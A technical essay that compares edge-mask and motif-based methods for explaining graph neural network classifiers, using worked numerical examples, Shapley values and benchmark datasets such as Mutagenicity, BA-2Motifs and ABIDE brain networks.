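# Explaining Graph Neural Network Classifiers with Motifs Instead of Edges

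## Graph classifiers, motifs and what an explanation is made of

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. If the model returns a class or a class probability for the whole graph, it is a graph classifier. For a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, the output may be the probability that the compound is toxic. For an online discussion, with users as nodes and an edge wherever one user replied to another, the output may be the type of forum. *TUDataset* (2020), by Morris, Kriege and colleagues, includes this task in its collection. The model computes its output through layers of learned arithmetic and does not produce an explanation. GNNExplainer (2019) was the first general method for producing one, and many others have followed.

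Most explanation methods explain a decision through the classifier's own inputs, by assigning an importance weight to every edge (an edge mask) and reporting the edges with the highest weights. Others use larger units, such as a ring of atoms, a densely connected group of brain regions or a rule about which fragments occur together. *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs* (Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2022) argues for using motifs, which are small connected patterns of nodes and edges, because they encode more information than single edges and are easier for people to understand. This approach separates the input space, which is the set of quantities the classifier takes as input (edges and node features), from the explanation vocabulary, which is the set of things an explanation may mention.

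### From a graph to a prediction

A computer stores a graph with n nodes as two tables. The adjacency matrix A is n × n, with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node, which in a molecule might encode the atom's chemical element. Building these tables already involves modelling choices. Morris and colleagues point out that some molecular datasets include hydrogen atoms as nodes and others leave them out.

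Take four nodes and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, which form a triangle with a tail:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\1&0&1&0\\1&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A graph neural network processes this by message passing, in which each node repeatedly updates its own vector from those of its neighbours. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, write one layer as three steps. Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector of node i after layer l, and $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours:

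$$m_{ij}^{l}=\text{message}(h_i^{l-1},h_j^{l-1}),\quad m_i^{l}=\text{aggregate}(\{m_{ij}^{l}: j\in N_i\}),\quad h_i^{l}=\text{update}(m_i^{l},h_i^{l-1})$$

A simple example shows the mechanism. Every node starts with the number 1. The message from each neighbour is that neighbour's current number, aggregation sums the messages, and the update adds this sum to the node's own number.

| Node | Neighbours | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
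|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Sum | | 4 | 12 | 38 |

The bottom row is the pooling step, or readout, which turns the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph. A final function turns the pooled value $s$ into a probability. With the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-(s-37)})$, the triangle with a tail gets 0.73. A square, which also has four nodes and four edges, pools to 36 after two layers and gets 0.27.

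After one layer, however, both graphs pool to 12, because a single layer of this kind adds the number of nodes to twice the number of edges, and both graphs have the same number of each. The second layer separates the graphs because each node's number now also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. No entry in the table represents the triangle, although the triangle distinguishes the two graphs.

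Real networks use vectors instead of single numbers, and training sets the weights inside the three functions. Variants differ mostly in these functions. For example, graph convolutional networks average the incoming messages, while graph attention networks learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Pooling also varies. A classifier in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) starts every node at 1, as above, applies three layers, sums the node vectors and converts the result to class probabilities. Morris and colleagues take the mean instead, which discards the graph's size unless the node vectors already reflect it.

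### Which prediction, which model, how general

Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph. Node classification labels each node separately; *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) gives the example of predicting a paper's topic in a citation network. In a graph neural network with L layers, a node's label depends only on what lies within L steps of that node, so an explanation can only come from there. A graph's label can depend on every node and edge, because pooling combines information from the whole graph. Many explanation methods were first developed for node classification, and good results there are weak evidence of how well they explain graph classification.

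An explanation method may take a finished classifier as given or replace it with one that is interpretable by design. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, call these post-hoc and self-interpretable methods. Post-hoc methods leave the trained weights fixed, and some only need to submit graphs to the classifier and record its outputs. A typical self-interpretable model has one module that selects a subgraph and another that predicts from it, and the two are trained together. A post-hoc method may pick out features that merely correlate with the task, while a self-interpretable model is often less accurate because of its interpretable design.

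A classifier can be easy to explain without losing accuracy. In *Explainable Classification of Brain Networks via Contrast Subgraphs*, Lanciano, Bonchi and Gionis (2020) used two features to classify the brain networks of 101 children as autistic or typically developed. Each feature counts the edges inside a chosen set of brain regions. Average accuracy was 86%, compared with 72% for the best of four more complex methods. The result is encouraging, but each test set held only about 20 children, and none of the four other methods was a graph neural network of the kind described above.

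Explanations also differ in scope. An instance-level explanation covers one prediction, for example that a nitro group raised the score of a particular molecule. A class-level explanation describes how the classifier recognises mutagenic molecules in general. Kakkad and colleagues note that instance-level explanations can be more accurate for individual cases, but that their number grows with the dataset until there are too many to read.

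PGExplainer, the method of Luo and colleagues, trains one explanation network on a whole set of graphs, but it still returns edge weights for one graph at a time rather than a class-level explanation. XGNN explains a class by generating a new graph to represent it, and that graph need not occur inside any real input.

### Node identity

The numbering of atoms in a molecule is arbitrary. Renumbering the four nodes of the example would reorder the table, but the pooled value would still be 38. In other datasets, nodes have identity, which means that node 17 stands for the same thing in every graph.

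Brain networks are the standard case. Lanciano and colleagues start from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which uses blood flow and oxygenation as a proxy for neural activity. An atlas divides the brain into 116 regions, and each scan yields a time series for each region. They compute the correlation between every pair of time series and draw an edge where it exceeds the 80th percentile. Each person is thus represented by a graph on the same 116 nodes, and only the edges differ. An edge between regions 17 and 42 means the same thing in two people, so researchers can compare how common it is in each group.

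A classifier that starts every node from the same value and sums over the nodes at the end cannot use this correspondence, which Lanciano and colleagues consider "a fatal loss of information". Perotti and colleagues restore the correspondence by using the identity matrix as the feature matrix. Each node then starts from a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, which identifies the node's region.

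### Three meanings of "motif"

The word comes from several fields, and authors on graph explanation do not always state which sense they intend.

In network science, a motif is a pattern that occurs more often than expected by chance. A well-known example is the feed-forward loop in biological networks, in which A acts on B and both act on C. The triangle in the four-node example is not a motif by this standard, because 12 of the 15 ways to place four edges among four numbered nodes contain a triangle.

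Chemists use "motif" for a type of fragment, such as a ring or a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms). A fragment that occurs several times in a molecule still counts as one motif. *MotifExplainer* (Yu and Gao, 2022) defines motifs as "recurrent and statistically significant patterns", but its extraction rules work with types and don't test whether a pattern occurs more often than expected by chance. For molecules, it uses RECAP and BRICS, two established procedures for cutting a molecule into fragments. For other graphs, it takes every cycle and then every edge outside the cycles.

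For identity-aware graphs, Perotti and colleagues define a motif as a connected set of edges between specific, named nodes, so a triangle on nodes 1, 2 and 3 is a different motif from a triangle on nodes 2, 3 and 4. To check whether a brain network contains such a motif, a program only has to look up a short list of edges. By contrast, to find a fragment in a molecule, it has to search for every place where the pattern fits, which takes a lot of computation in large collections.

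Under any of these definitions, a motif is only a candidate explanation. Luo and colleagues observe that carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so their presence does little to distinguish the two classes.

### Dividing credit: the Shapley value

Once the units of explanation are fixed, the next task is to divide the credit for a prediction among them. Many methods borrow the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It is a player's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players can join. For a set N of n players, where v(S) is what the group S achieves on its own, player i receives

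$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Suppose player A alone earns 10, player B alone earns 20, the two together earn 50, and an empty group earns nothing. With two players, both weights equal ½. A adds 10 when joining first and 50 − 20 = 30 when joining second, so A receives ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 20. B adds 20 when joining first and 50 − 10 = 40 when joining second, so B receives 30. The shares add up to 50. Each includes half of the surplus of 20 that A and B earn only by working together, so a reader can't tell from the two shares alone that the players did better together.

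Exact calculation requires the value of every possible group. There are 1,024 groups for 10 players, and the number doubles with each additional player. When the players are motifs, v is the classifier's output for a graph with some of the motifs missing.

The weights in the original literature are worth checking, because the formula that Perotti and colleagues print has a different fraction, which gives ⅓ and 1/9 for two players. With those weights, A and B in the example above would receive about 7 and 11, far less than the 50 they earned together.

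### The recurring datasets

The Mutagenicity dataset contains 4,337 molecules of about 30 atoms each. *MAGE* (2024) describes them as labelled by their mutagenic effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Luo and colleagues treat the amino group (NH₂) and the nitro group (NO₂) as the motifs of the mutagenic class, and name none for the non-mutagenic class.

MUTAG is strictly a separate and much smaller dataset, with 188 molecules of about 18 atoms each, according to *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025). All of them are nitro compounds, so the mere presence of a nitro group cannot separate the two classes.

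The name "MUTAG" is ambiguous, because both Luo and colleagues and Kakkad and colleagues use it for the larger set. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) created a third version by keeping only 1,768 of the 4,337 molecules, those whose label matches the presence or absence of five chosen chemical groups. An explanation method that looks for such groups has an easier task on this version. Scores reported for "MUTAG" are comparable only if the number of molecules is the same.

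BA-2Motifs is an artificial dataset of 1,000 graphs with 25 nodes each. Each is a random graph with either a five-node cycle or a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) attached, and the attached shape determines the class. All nodes have identical features, so only structure can distinguish the classes. However, a house has six edges and a cycle has five, so the number of edges is itself a clue.

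ABIDE, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange, supplies brain scans of autistic and typically developed people. Lanciano and colleagues used its scans of the 49 autistic and 52 typically developed children mentioned above. Perotti and colleagues used scans of 403 autistic and 468 typically developed people. Their graphs have 110 brain regions as nodes and the strongest 10% of connections as edges.

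## Deciding whether edge scores are enough

An edge explanation of a molecule gives one score per bond, or about 31 scores for an average molecule in the Mutagenicity dataset. A chemist who wants to know whether a nitro group raised the prediction has to infer it from the bond scores. Whether this is possible depends on how the method produces the scores and how the classifier combines edges.

### How a method learns edge weights

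GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph that still leads the classifier to its original prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, state the goal as maximising the mutual information between the prediction Y and the subgraph $G_S$. Leaving node features aside, this is

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y,G_S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S)$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals zero when one class has probability 1. The trained classifier does not change, so H(Y) is a constant, and the task reduces to finding the subgraph that leaves the classifier least uncertain. A graph with 31 edges has about 2.1 billion subsets of edges, too many to try. GNNExplainer therefore replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a weight between 0 and 1:

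1. Give each edge a trainable number $M_{ij}$ and convert it to a weight $\sigma(M_{ij})$ with the logistic function. A number of 2 gives a weight of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12.
2. Multiply each edge's entry in the adjacency matrix by its weight, which weakens the messages along that edge, and run the classifier on the result.
3. Compute the loss below, adjust the numbers to reduce it, and return to step 1.
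4. When the numbers settle, delete the edges with low weights. The remaining edges are the explanation.

$$-\log P(\hat y\mid A\odot\sigma(M))\;+\;\alpha\sum_{(i,j)}\sigma(M_{ij})\;+\;\beta\,H(\sigma(M))$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The logarithm penalises masks that lower the probability of the predicted class, the α term penalises large explanations, and the β term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The derivation assumes a convex objective, which neural networks do not have. Ying and colleagues justify the method by its results.

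GNNExplainer repeats this optimisation for every graph. PGExplainer's shared explanation network is a small neural network (an MLP) that predicts the weights instead. Its input for an edge is the pair of vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the classifier has computed for the two endpoints:

$$\omega_{ij}=\text{MLP}([z_i;z_j]),\qquad \hat e_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+\omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

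The number ε is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. For an edge with ω = 2 at τ = 2, ε = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.73 and ε = 0.1 gives 0.48. As τ approaches 0, this edge's weight approaches 1 in 88% of draws and 0 in the rest. During training, PGExplainer draws several such masks per graph, runs the classifier on each masked graph, and adjusts the MLP until the predictions match the original ones. To explain a prediction, it ranks the graph's edges by ω and keeps the top ones.

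Luo and colleagues found PGExplainer up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer on new cases. For graph classification, they report a relative improvement in AUC of up to 24.7%. AUC here is the probability that a random edge inside the known motif scores higher than a random edge outside it. Ying and colleagues had measured accuracy only for node classification and illustrated graph classification with example pictures.

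Both methods treat each edge's selection as independent, so the probability of a subgraph is the product of the probabilities of its edges. The edge weights affect one another during training because the classifier processes all the edges together, but the output includes no weight for a pair or larger group of edges.

### Cut-offs and scattered edges

Turning edge scores into a subgraph requires a threshold, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. For artificial datasets, Ying and colleagues set the number of edges to the size of the planted motif. For real data they chose 10 edges, and Luo and colleagues did the same for mutagenic molecules. A nitro group has only two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, so a ten-edge explanation of a molecule with one nitro group must include other bonds, whatever the classifier responds to. AUC does not reveal this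 problem, because it depends only on how the edges are ranked.

Keeping a fixed percentage of edges is no better, because a cut that leaves one prediction untouched may overturn another. Li and colleagues propose fixing the agreement with the classifier instead. For predicted class c, their measure is

$$EC=1-\frac{|P(c\mid G)-P(c\mid G_S)|}{P(c\mid G)}$$

If the classifier returns 0.80 for the whole graph and 0.72 for the subgraph, EC is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. A reader can then look for the smallest subgraph with an EC of at least 0.9. The reader still has to choose that threshold, but a 10% change in the prediction is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.6 on a learned scale. Li and colleagues tested the measure on node classification in citation networks, but the formula isn't specific to that task.

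The selected edges may also lie far apart. In node classification, the important edges tend to form one connected piece around the node in question, but Ying and colleagues warn that explanations of graph classification need not be connected. They suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when a chemist expects a functional group. That rule could discard one of the two nitro groups in p-dinitrobenzene, which sit at opposite ends of a carbon ring.

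Luo and colleagues describe an optional penalty that encourages edges that share a node to have similar weights. They left it out of their main comparison and demonstrated it on a node-classification example. Even a connected explanation can include only part of a meaningful unit. They show a GNNExplainer result that contains carbon rings but only part of a nitro group.

Perotti and colleagues object that scores for every node and edge may "overwhelm" readers "with scattered information". How serious this is depends on the reader and the graph, and only user studies can measure it. Edge scores worked well in Ying and colleagues' examples from Reddit, where the edges selected in question-and-answer threads joined two or three users to many others, and the star shape was easy to see in a drawing. But a person had to recognise the star in each drawing, so someone with a thousand threads would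 have to look at a thousand drawings.

### Connections that are absent

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer multiply existing edges by a weight, which leaves every 0 in the adjacency matrix at 0, so their masks cannot show that a prediction depends on a missing edge. Most pairs of nodes have no edge and fall outside the mask. A molecule of 30 atoms has 435 pairs, of which about 31 are bonded. The brain networks of Perotti and colleagues have 5,995 pairs of regions, of which about 600 are connected. If a classifier predicts autism because two regions are not connected, weights on those 600 edges cannot show that reason.

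Edge masks leave out absent edges because of how the masking is done, but edge scores could cover them too. A method could add each missing edge in turn and query the classifier again, which would take about 5,400 extra queries per brain network. Perotti and colleagues include a masking option that adds missing edges, but they apply it to motifs. A motif explanation that lists only structures present in the graph also leaves out absent edges.

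### Why edge scores do not add up to a group's importance

Adding the scores of the bonds in a nitro group is not a valid way to measure the group's importance. Two toy classifiers show why. In both, an edge's score is its removal effect, the drop in the classifier's output when only that edge is removed.

The all-three classifier returns 1 if edges 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are all present, and 0 otherwise. The either-edge classifier returns 1 if edge 1–2 or edge 1–3 is present, and 0 otherwise. The input graph contains the whole triangle, so both classifiers return 1 at the start.

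| | All-three classifier | Either-edge classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Group of edges | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | 1–2, 1–3 |
| Effect of removing each edge alone | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sum of these effects | 3 | 0 |
| Effect of removing the whole group | 1 | 1 |

Adding the edge scores gives three times the group's true effect for the classifier that needs all three edges. For the classifier that needs only one of two edges, the sum is zero, even though the two edges together decide the prediction.

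No formula can calculate a group's effect from its edge scores alone. In the either-edge classifier, edges 1–2 and 1–3 both score 0, but removing the pair has an effect of 1. Both edges also score 0 in a classifier that ignores them, but there removing the pair has an effect of 0. Because the same scores occur with different group effects, finding the group effect requires another query with both edges missing.

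Learned masks have a related problem. For the either-edge classifier, one edge is enough to preserve the prediction, so the size penalty favours a mask that keeps one and drops the other. The resulting weights of 1 and 0 look the same as those for a classifier that depends only on edge 1–2. Shapley values add up to the full prediction, but the values for a smaller group of edges need not add up to that group's effect. In the all-three classifier, each edge receives ⅓, so two edges receive ⅔ in total, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Interaction indices are designed to measure such joint effects directly.

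Ying and colleagues noted in 2019 that an edge may matter only when another path completes a cycle with it, and that a simple linear combination cannot describe such joint contributions.

### What edge gradients explain

An edge gradient is the rate at which the classifier's output changes as an edge's weight changes, usually measured at full weight. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) connects these gradients to GNNExplainer, which follows them when it adjusts its mask. The paper proves that the best weight for an edge is 1 if increasing its weight always supports the predicted class, and 0 if increasing it always opposes the class. The size penalty also pushes the weights of irrelevant edges to 0. A weight of 0 can therefore mean that the edge had no influence or that it was evidence against the prediction.

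He and Mishne confirmed this with a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer gave a weight of 0 both to edges from the opposing colour and to edges from grey nodes, which carry no information. When they ran it on the opposite class, it returned the opposing edges. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first nearly reproduced the raw gradients, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 would mean identical proportions). A user of GNNExplainer can recover negative evidence in a two-class problem by running it twice, once for each class.

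For graph classification, however, almost all edge gradients changed sign as the edge weight went from 1 to 0 on two molecular datasets and one of sentences represented as graphs. An edge may therefore support the prediction at full weight but oppose it at a lower weight, so its gradient at full weight is an unreliable guide to the effect of removing it.

He and Mishne also identify a case in which addition is exact, which requires a linear network, with no nonlinear function between its layers, and removing edges from one layer at a time. But deleting an edge from the input graph removes it from every layer. The four-node example from the background section, a triangle with a tail, shows the difference. Its two layers only add numbers, and the pooled value is 38.

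| Edge removed | Fall in pooled value, edge removed from the graph | Fall in pooled value, edge removed from layer 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 | 6 |
| 1–3 | 12 | 7 |
| 2–3 | 12 | 7 |
| 3–4 | 10 | 6 |
| Sum of the four | 44 | 26 |
| All four removed at once | 34 | 26 |

Within layer 2, the edges' individual effects sum to their joint effect. In the input graph, the sum exceeds the joint effect by 10, even though this network only adds, because a message can travel over two edges in succession, for example from node 1 through node 2 to node 3. Removing either edge blocks the message, so its full effect is counted for both edges. The graph has five such paths, each carrying one message in each direction, which accounts for the excess of 10.

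Scoring each edge separately at each layer restores additivity only for linear networks, and it gives the reader several numbers per edge. He and Mishne acknowledge that their theory mostly covers linear networks with two classes and considers edges one at a time.

### The case for edges

Edge scores don't require a list of structures prepared in advance. A method that scores motifs can report only on the motifs it was given, so it will miss a chemical group missing from its list, while edge scores can still draw attention to that region of the molecule. Edge scores also suit studies where the finding is a single connection. If a classifier of brain networks relies on the connection between two named regions, placing that edge in a larger motif would obscure the result.

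Edges can also be combined into larger explanations. In *EiG-Search*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue for edge-induced subgraphs, which consist of chosen edges and their endpoints. The common alternative is to choose nodes and include every edge between them. If three nodes form a triangle, this method cannot express an explanation that uses only two of its sides. It can also produce isolated nodes with no structure to interpret.

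Lu and colleagues prove that edge selection does at least as well as node selection on two measures. The first, which they call exhaustiveness, is the share of possible connected subgraphs that a technique can produce, and edge selection has a real advantage there. The second, intuitiveness, is the share of connected pieces in the explanation that contain at least one edge. Every edge-induced subgraph scores 1 on intuitiveness by definition, even if it consists of ten isolated bonds scattered across a molecule, so this result does not answer the objection about scattered information.

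EiG-Search removes each edge in turn and ranks the edges by the effect. (Lu and colleagues, who developed the method, call the score a "linear gradient", but He and Mishne show that, as normally used, it equals the removal effect.) The method then builds subgraphs from the top two edges, the top three and so on, tests each one against the classifier, and picks the one with the highest value of Fidelity⁺ − Fidelity⁻. Fidelity⁺ is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the subgraph is removed, and Fidelity⁻ is the fall when only the subgraph is kept. For a graph with 31 edges, the method thus tests about 30 subgraphs instead of all 2.1 billion possible ones. The size of the explanation can also differ between graphs, which matters for a classifier that detects nitro groups, because p-dinitrobenzene has two groups and needs twice as many edges as nitrobenzene, which has one.

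The search handles the all-three classifier correctly. It ranks the three triangle edges above all others, and those three are enough to reach the maximum score. It does badly on the either-edge classifier, because every removal effect is 0 and all the edges tie. The score reaches its maximum only once the growing subgraph contains both important edges. In a graph with 30 edges, if ties are broken at random, the later of the two ranks about 21st on average, so the explanation includes about 19 irrelevant edges.

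In experiments on BA-2Motifs and three molecular datasets, EiG-Search achieved higher fidelity than the ten or so methods that Lu and colleagues compared it with. The comparison favors EiG-Search, because it chooses its subgraph by the same measure. To account for this, they added the same search to five of the other methods. Those methods' fidelity improved but stayed below EiG-Search's, which suggests that ranking edges by the effect of removing them worked better than ranking them by learned masks or gradients.

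EiG-Search is also fast, averaging 0.14 seconds per Mutagenicity molecule, compared with 1.44 for GNNExplainer and about 420 for SubgraphX, which searches directly for important subgraphs. These results make EiG-Search a strong choice among edge methods, but they do not show whether a chemist would learn more from its subgraphs than from named fragments.

### Scoring edges in groups

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, address joint effects by scoring some edges together. Their motivating example is the nitro group, whose two nitrogen–oxygen bonds contribute more as a unit than the sum of their separate contributions. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides a graph into groups of nodes called granular balls:

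1. In a graph with n nodes, choose the √n nodes with the most neighbours as centres, and assign the other nodes to them by searching outwards from each centre.
2. For each ball, compute the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. Split the ball around its two best-connected nodes if the ratios of the two parts add up to more than the ratio of the whole. Repeat until no ball splits.
3. Remove each ball, and each edge between balls, and record the fall in the classifier's output.
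4. Keep every ball or edge whose effect exceeds the average effect of removing a single edge from the graph.

The first two steps never query the classifier, so the groups reflect the graph's shape, not which edges the classifier uses jointly. They may or may not match units a chemist would recognise. A ball consisting of a nitro group stays whole, because its ratio is ⅔ and the ratios of its parts would total ½. A ball consisting of a six-atom ring has a ratio of 1, but the ratios of two three-atom chains total 1⅓, so the rule cuts the ring in half.

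SeeExplainer had the highest fidelity in all 20 combinations of ten datasets and two types of classifier. Fidelity here is the difference between Fidelity⁺ and Fidelity⁻, multiplied by 100. On Mutagenicity with a graph convolutional network, SeeExplainer scored 87.7 and EiG-Search scored 57.7. The narrowest lead was 55.3 to 54.4, on a dataset of enzyme inhibitors. Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of the explanation separately. On MUTAG with a graph isomorphism network, the balls alone scored 16.1, the edges between them 11.5, and both together 64.2. The combined score exceeded the sum of the two separate scores in 11 of the 20 cases.

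These numbers are hard to attribute to synergy between edges. Chen and colleagues averaged the other methods' scores over explanations that left out 50% to 90% of the graph, while SeeExplainer returns a single subgraph whose size they do not report. A larger subgraph can score higher just because it takes more away when removed and preserves more when kept. The threshold in step 4 does not test for synergy either, because a ball of five edges with average effects that just add up has an effect five times the threshold. A proper test would compare each ball's effect with the sum of its edges' individual effects.

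Grouping does help when both edges of the either-edge classifier lie in the same ball, because removing the ball reveals their importance, which removing either edge alone misses.

### A test for when edges suffice

That comparison is also a practical way to decide whether edge scores are enough. You can run it on a sample of graphs. For each graph, the explanation method selects a set S of edges, and you query the classifier on the original graph, on the graph without each edge of S in turn, on the graph without all of S, and on S alone. For ten selected edges, this takes 13 queries per graph.

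| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The single-edge effects add up to the effect of removing S | Adding scores is reasonable for S as a whole |
| The sum is clearly larger | Some edges matter only in combination, as in the all-three classifier |
| The sum is clearly smaller | Some edges can replace one another, as in the either-edge classifier |
| S alone preserves the prediction, but removing S barely changes it | Another part of the graph can replace S |

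The effects of removing edges one at a time can add up to the effect of removing them all together even when the edges interact, because opposite errors can cancel. Suppose half of a classifier's output requires both of two edges, and the other half requires at least one of two other edges. The single-edge effects are ½, ½, 0 and 0, which add up to 1, and removing all four edges also has an effect of 1. Removing the edges in pairs reveals the interactions, but takes 45 more queries for ten edges. All of these queries use altered graphs that may be unlike the training data, so small discrepancies are weak evidence of interaction.

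Edge scores are enough if the sums agree across most of the sample, the selected edges stay much the same when the cut-off moves slightly, and the question concerns connections that are present. The reader must also be able to interpret the selected edges without first combining them into larger structures. A study of individual brain connections may well meet these conditions. For the importance of a nitro group, removing the whole group and querying the classifier gives a more direct answer, but the researcher has to decide beforehand which groups to test.

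## Separating the explanation's vocabulary from the model's input

A researcher can remove a whole nitro group from a molecule and query the classifier again. This gives an explanation in terms of chemical groups, even though the classifier takes only atoms and bonds as input. Perotti and colleagues generalize this into a principle they call decoupling: people should choose an explanation's vocabulary to suit its readers, regardless of the classifier's input format.

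### The argument for decoupling

The argument has five steps, and the support for them is uneven.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Most explanation methods remove or alter input features and measure the effect on the output. | Citations of existing methods |
| This forces explanations to use the same terms as the input. | The same citations |
| For graphs, those terms are edges, which serve readers poorly. | The argument that scores for every node and edge scatter the information |
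| Motifs carry more information than edges and are easier to understand. | Assumed |
| An explanation method should not depend on how the classifier works internally. | A practical reason: the classifier may be a program that only accepts queries |

Many explanation methods work by removing features, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 of them into one framework. A removal method doesn't have to explain a prediction in terms of single features, because it can remove several together and give the group one score. Perotti and colleagues cite LIME, a widely used method from 2016, as one that ranks input features, but LIME's design already separates the terms of the explanation from the model's input.

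The claim that motifs are easier to understand is untested. Perotti and colleagues report no study with readers and leave usability to future work with neuroscientists. They also call their focus on motifs arbitrary, since their method can equally score single edges or disconnected groups of edges. The case for choosing the explanation's vocabulary freely therefore doesn't depend on motifs being easier to read than edges.

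### LIME's interpretable representation

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who observe that the features a classifier uses may mean nothing to a person. An image classifier takes three colour values per pixel, and a text classifier may take word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. LIME describes the same inputs by an "interpretable representation", a list of 1s and 0s for the presence or absence of image patches or words. For an image, it works as follows:

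1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The original image is a list of 1s, one for each patch.
2. Choose random subsets of patches to keep, and grey out the others. Each subset gives a new image in the ordinary pixel format.
3. Run the classifier on every new image.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the 1s and 0s. Its coefficients are the patch scores.

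The fitted model g minimises

$$\sum_{z'}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

subject to a limit on the number of patches with a nonzero score. Here z′ is a list of 1s and 0s, z is the image made from it, f is the classifier, and π(z) gives more weight to images close to the original. An image of 200 × 200 pixels has 120,000 colour values, but Ribeiro and colleagues limited their image explanations to ten patches.

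The same idea applies to graphs, with motifs in place of patches. The classifier still receives an ordinary graph at every query, just as the image classifier still receives pixels.

An explanation's vocabulary can also be unable to express what a classifier does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. Similarly, a list of motifs cannot explain a graph classifier that responds only to the total number of edges. On the BA-2Motifs dataset, such a classifier could separate the classes by the house's extra edge. Deleting the house would change its output, and a motif explanation would attribute the prediction to the house.

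Larger units may not add information either. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found that LIME's patch scores resemble the sums of pixel scores from integrated gradients, a method that accumulates gradients between a baseline image and the original. Where that holds, patches shorten the explanation but add little information beyond the pixel scores.

### The formal statement

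A motif explanation of a graph G with edge set E requires three things:

- a vocabulary of m motifs, $M_1,\dots,M_m$, where $M_i$ has the edge set $E_i$;
- a map that turns every subset S of the vocabulary into an altered graph $G_S$, in which the motifs in S are masked;
- a classifier B that returns a class probability for each altered graph.

Together they define a function on subsets, $v(S)=B(G_S)$. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that every removal-based explanation uses such a function. The explanation method then condenses the function's values into scores. GRAPHSHAP, the method of Perotti and colleagues, does this with a Shapley-style weighted average.

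This definition formally requires only that the classifier accept every $G_S$ as input, so the motifs don't have to match the classifier's input features. Brain networks meet this requirement because any set of edges among the same 110 regions is a valid input.

A valid input may still differ from everything in the training data. The brain graphs of Perotti and colleagues all have the same number of edges, about 600, so deleting even ten produces a graph unlike any in the dataset.

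### What the choice of map involves

Perotti and colleagues define two maps. "Remove" deletes every edge that belongs to a masked motif. "Toggle" deletes those edges if they are present and adds them if they are absent:

$$\text{remove: } E\setminus\bigcup_{M_i\in S}E_i \qquad\qquad \text{toggle: } E\,\triangle\bigcup_{M_i\in S}E_i$$

The symbol △ keeps the edges that appear in exactly one of the two sets.

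The two maps can produce opposite results for the same motif. For example, the triangle with a tail from the background section has edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, and the two-layer network gives it a pooled value of 38. The motif is the path 1–2–4, which consists of edges 1–2 and 2–4, but the graph contains only edge 1–2.

- Removing the motif deletes edge 1–2, and the pooled value falls to 28.
- Toggling it deletes edge 1–2 and adds edge 2–4. The result is again a triangle with a tail, now on different nodes, and the pooled value stays at 38.

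The motif has an effect of 10 under one map and 0 under the other. Neither number comes from comparing a graph that has the motif with one that lacks it, because the path 1–2–4 is incomplete before and after both changes.

Like edge masks, "remove" always gives a score of zero to a motif with no edges in the graph. "Toggle" can give such a motif a nonzero score, but only by inserting connections that the scan did not show. When a motif is partly present, "toggle" deletes its existing edges and adds its missing ones, so the result is hard to describe as either the presence or the absence of the motif.

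Motifs can share edges, which causes a further difficulty. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, note that image patches do not overlap, so each list of 1s and 0s corresponds to exactly one altered image, which helps to keep explanations unique. But if one motif lies entirely inside another, masking only the larger one gives the same graph as masking both, so two different lists correspond to the same graph.

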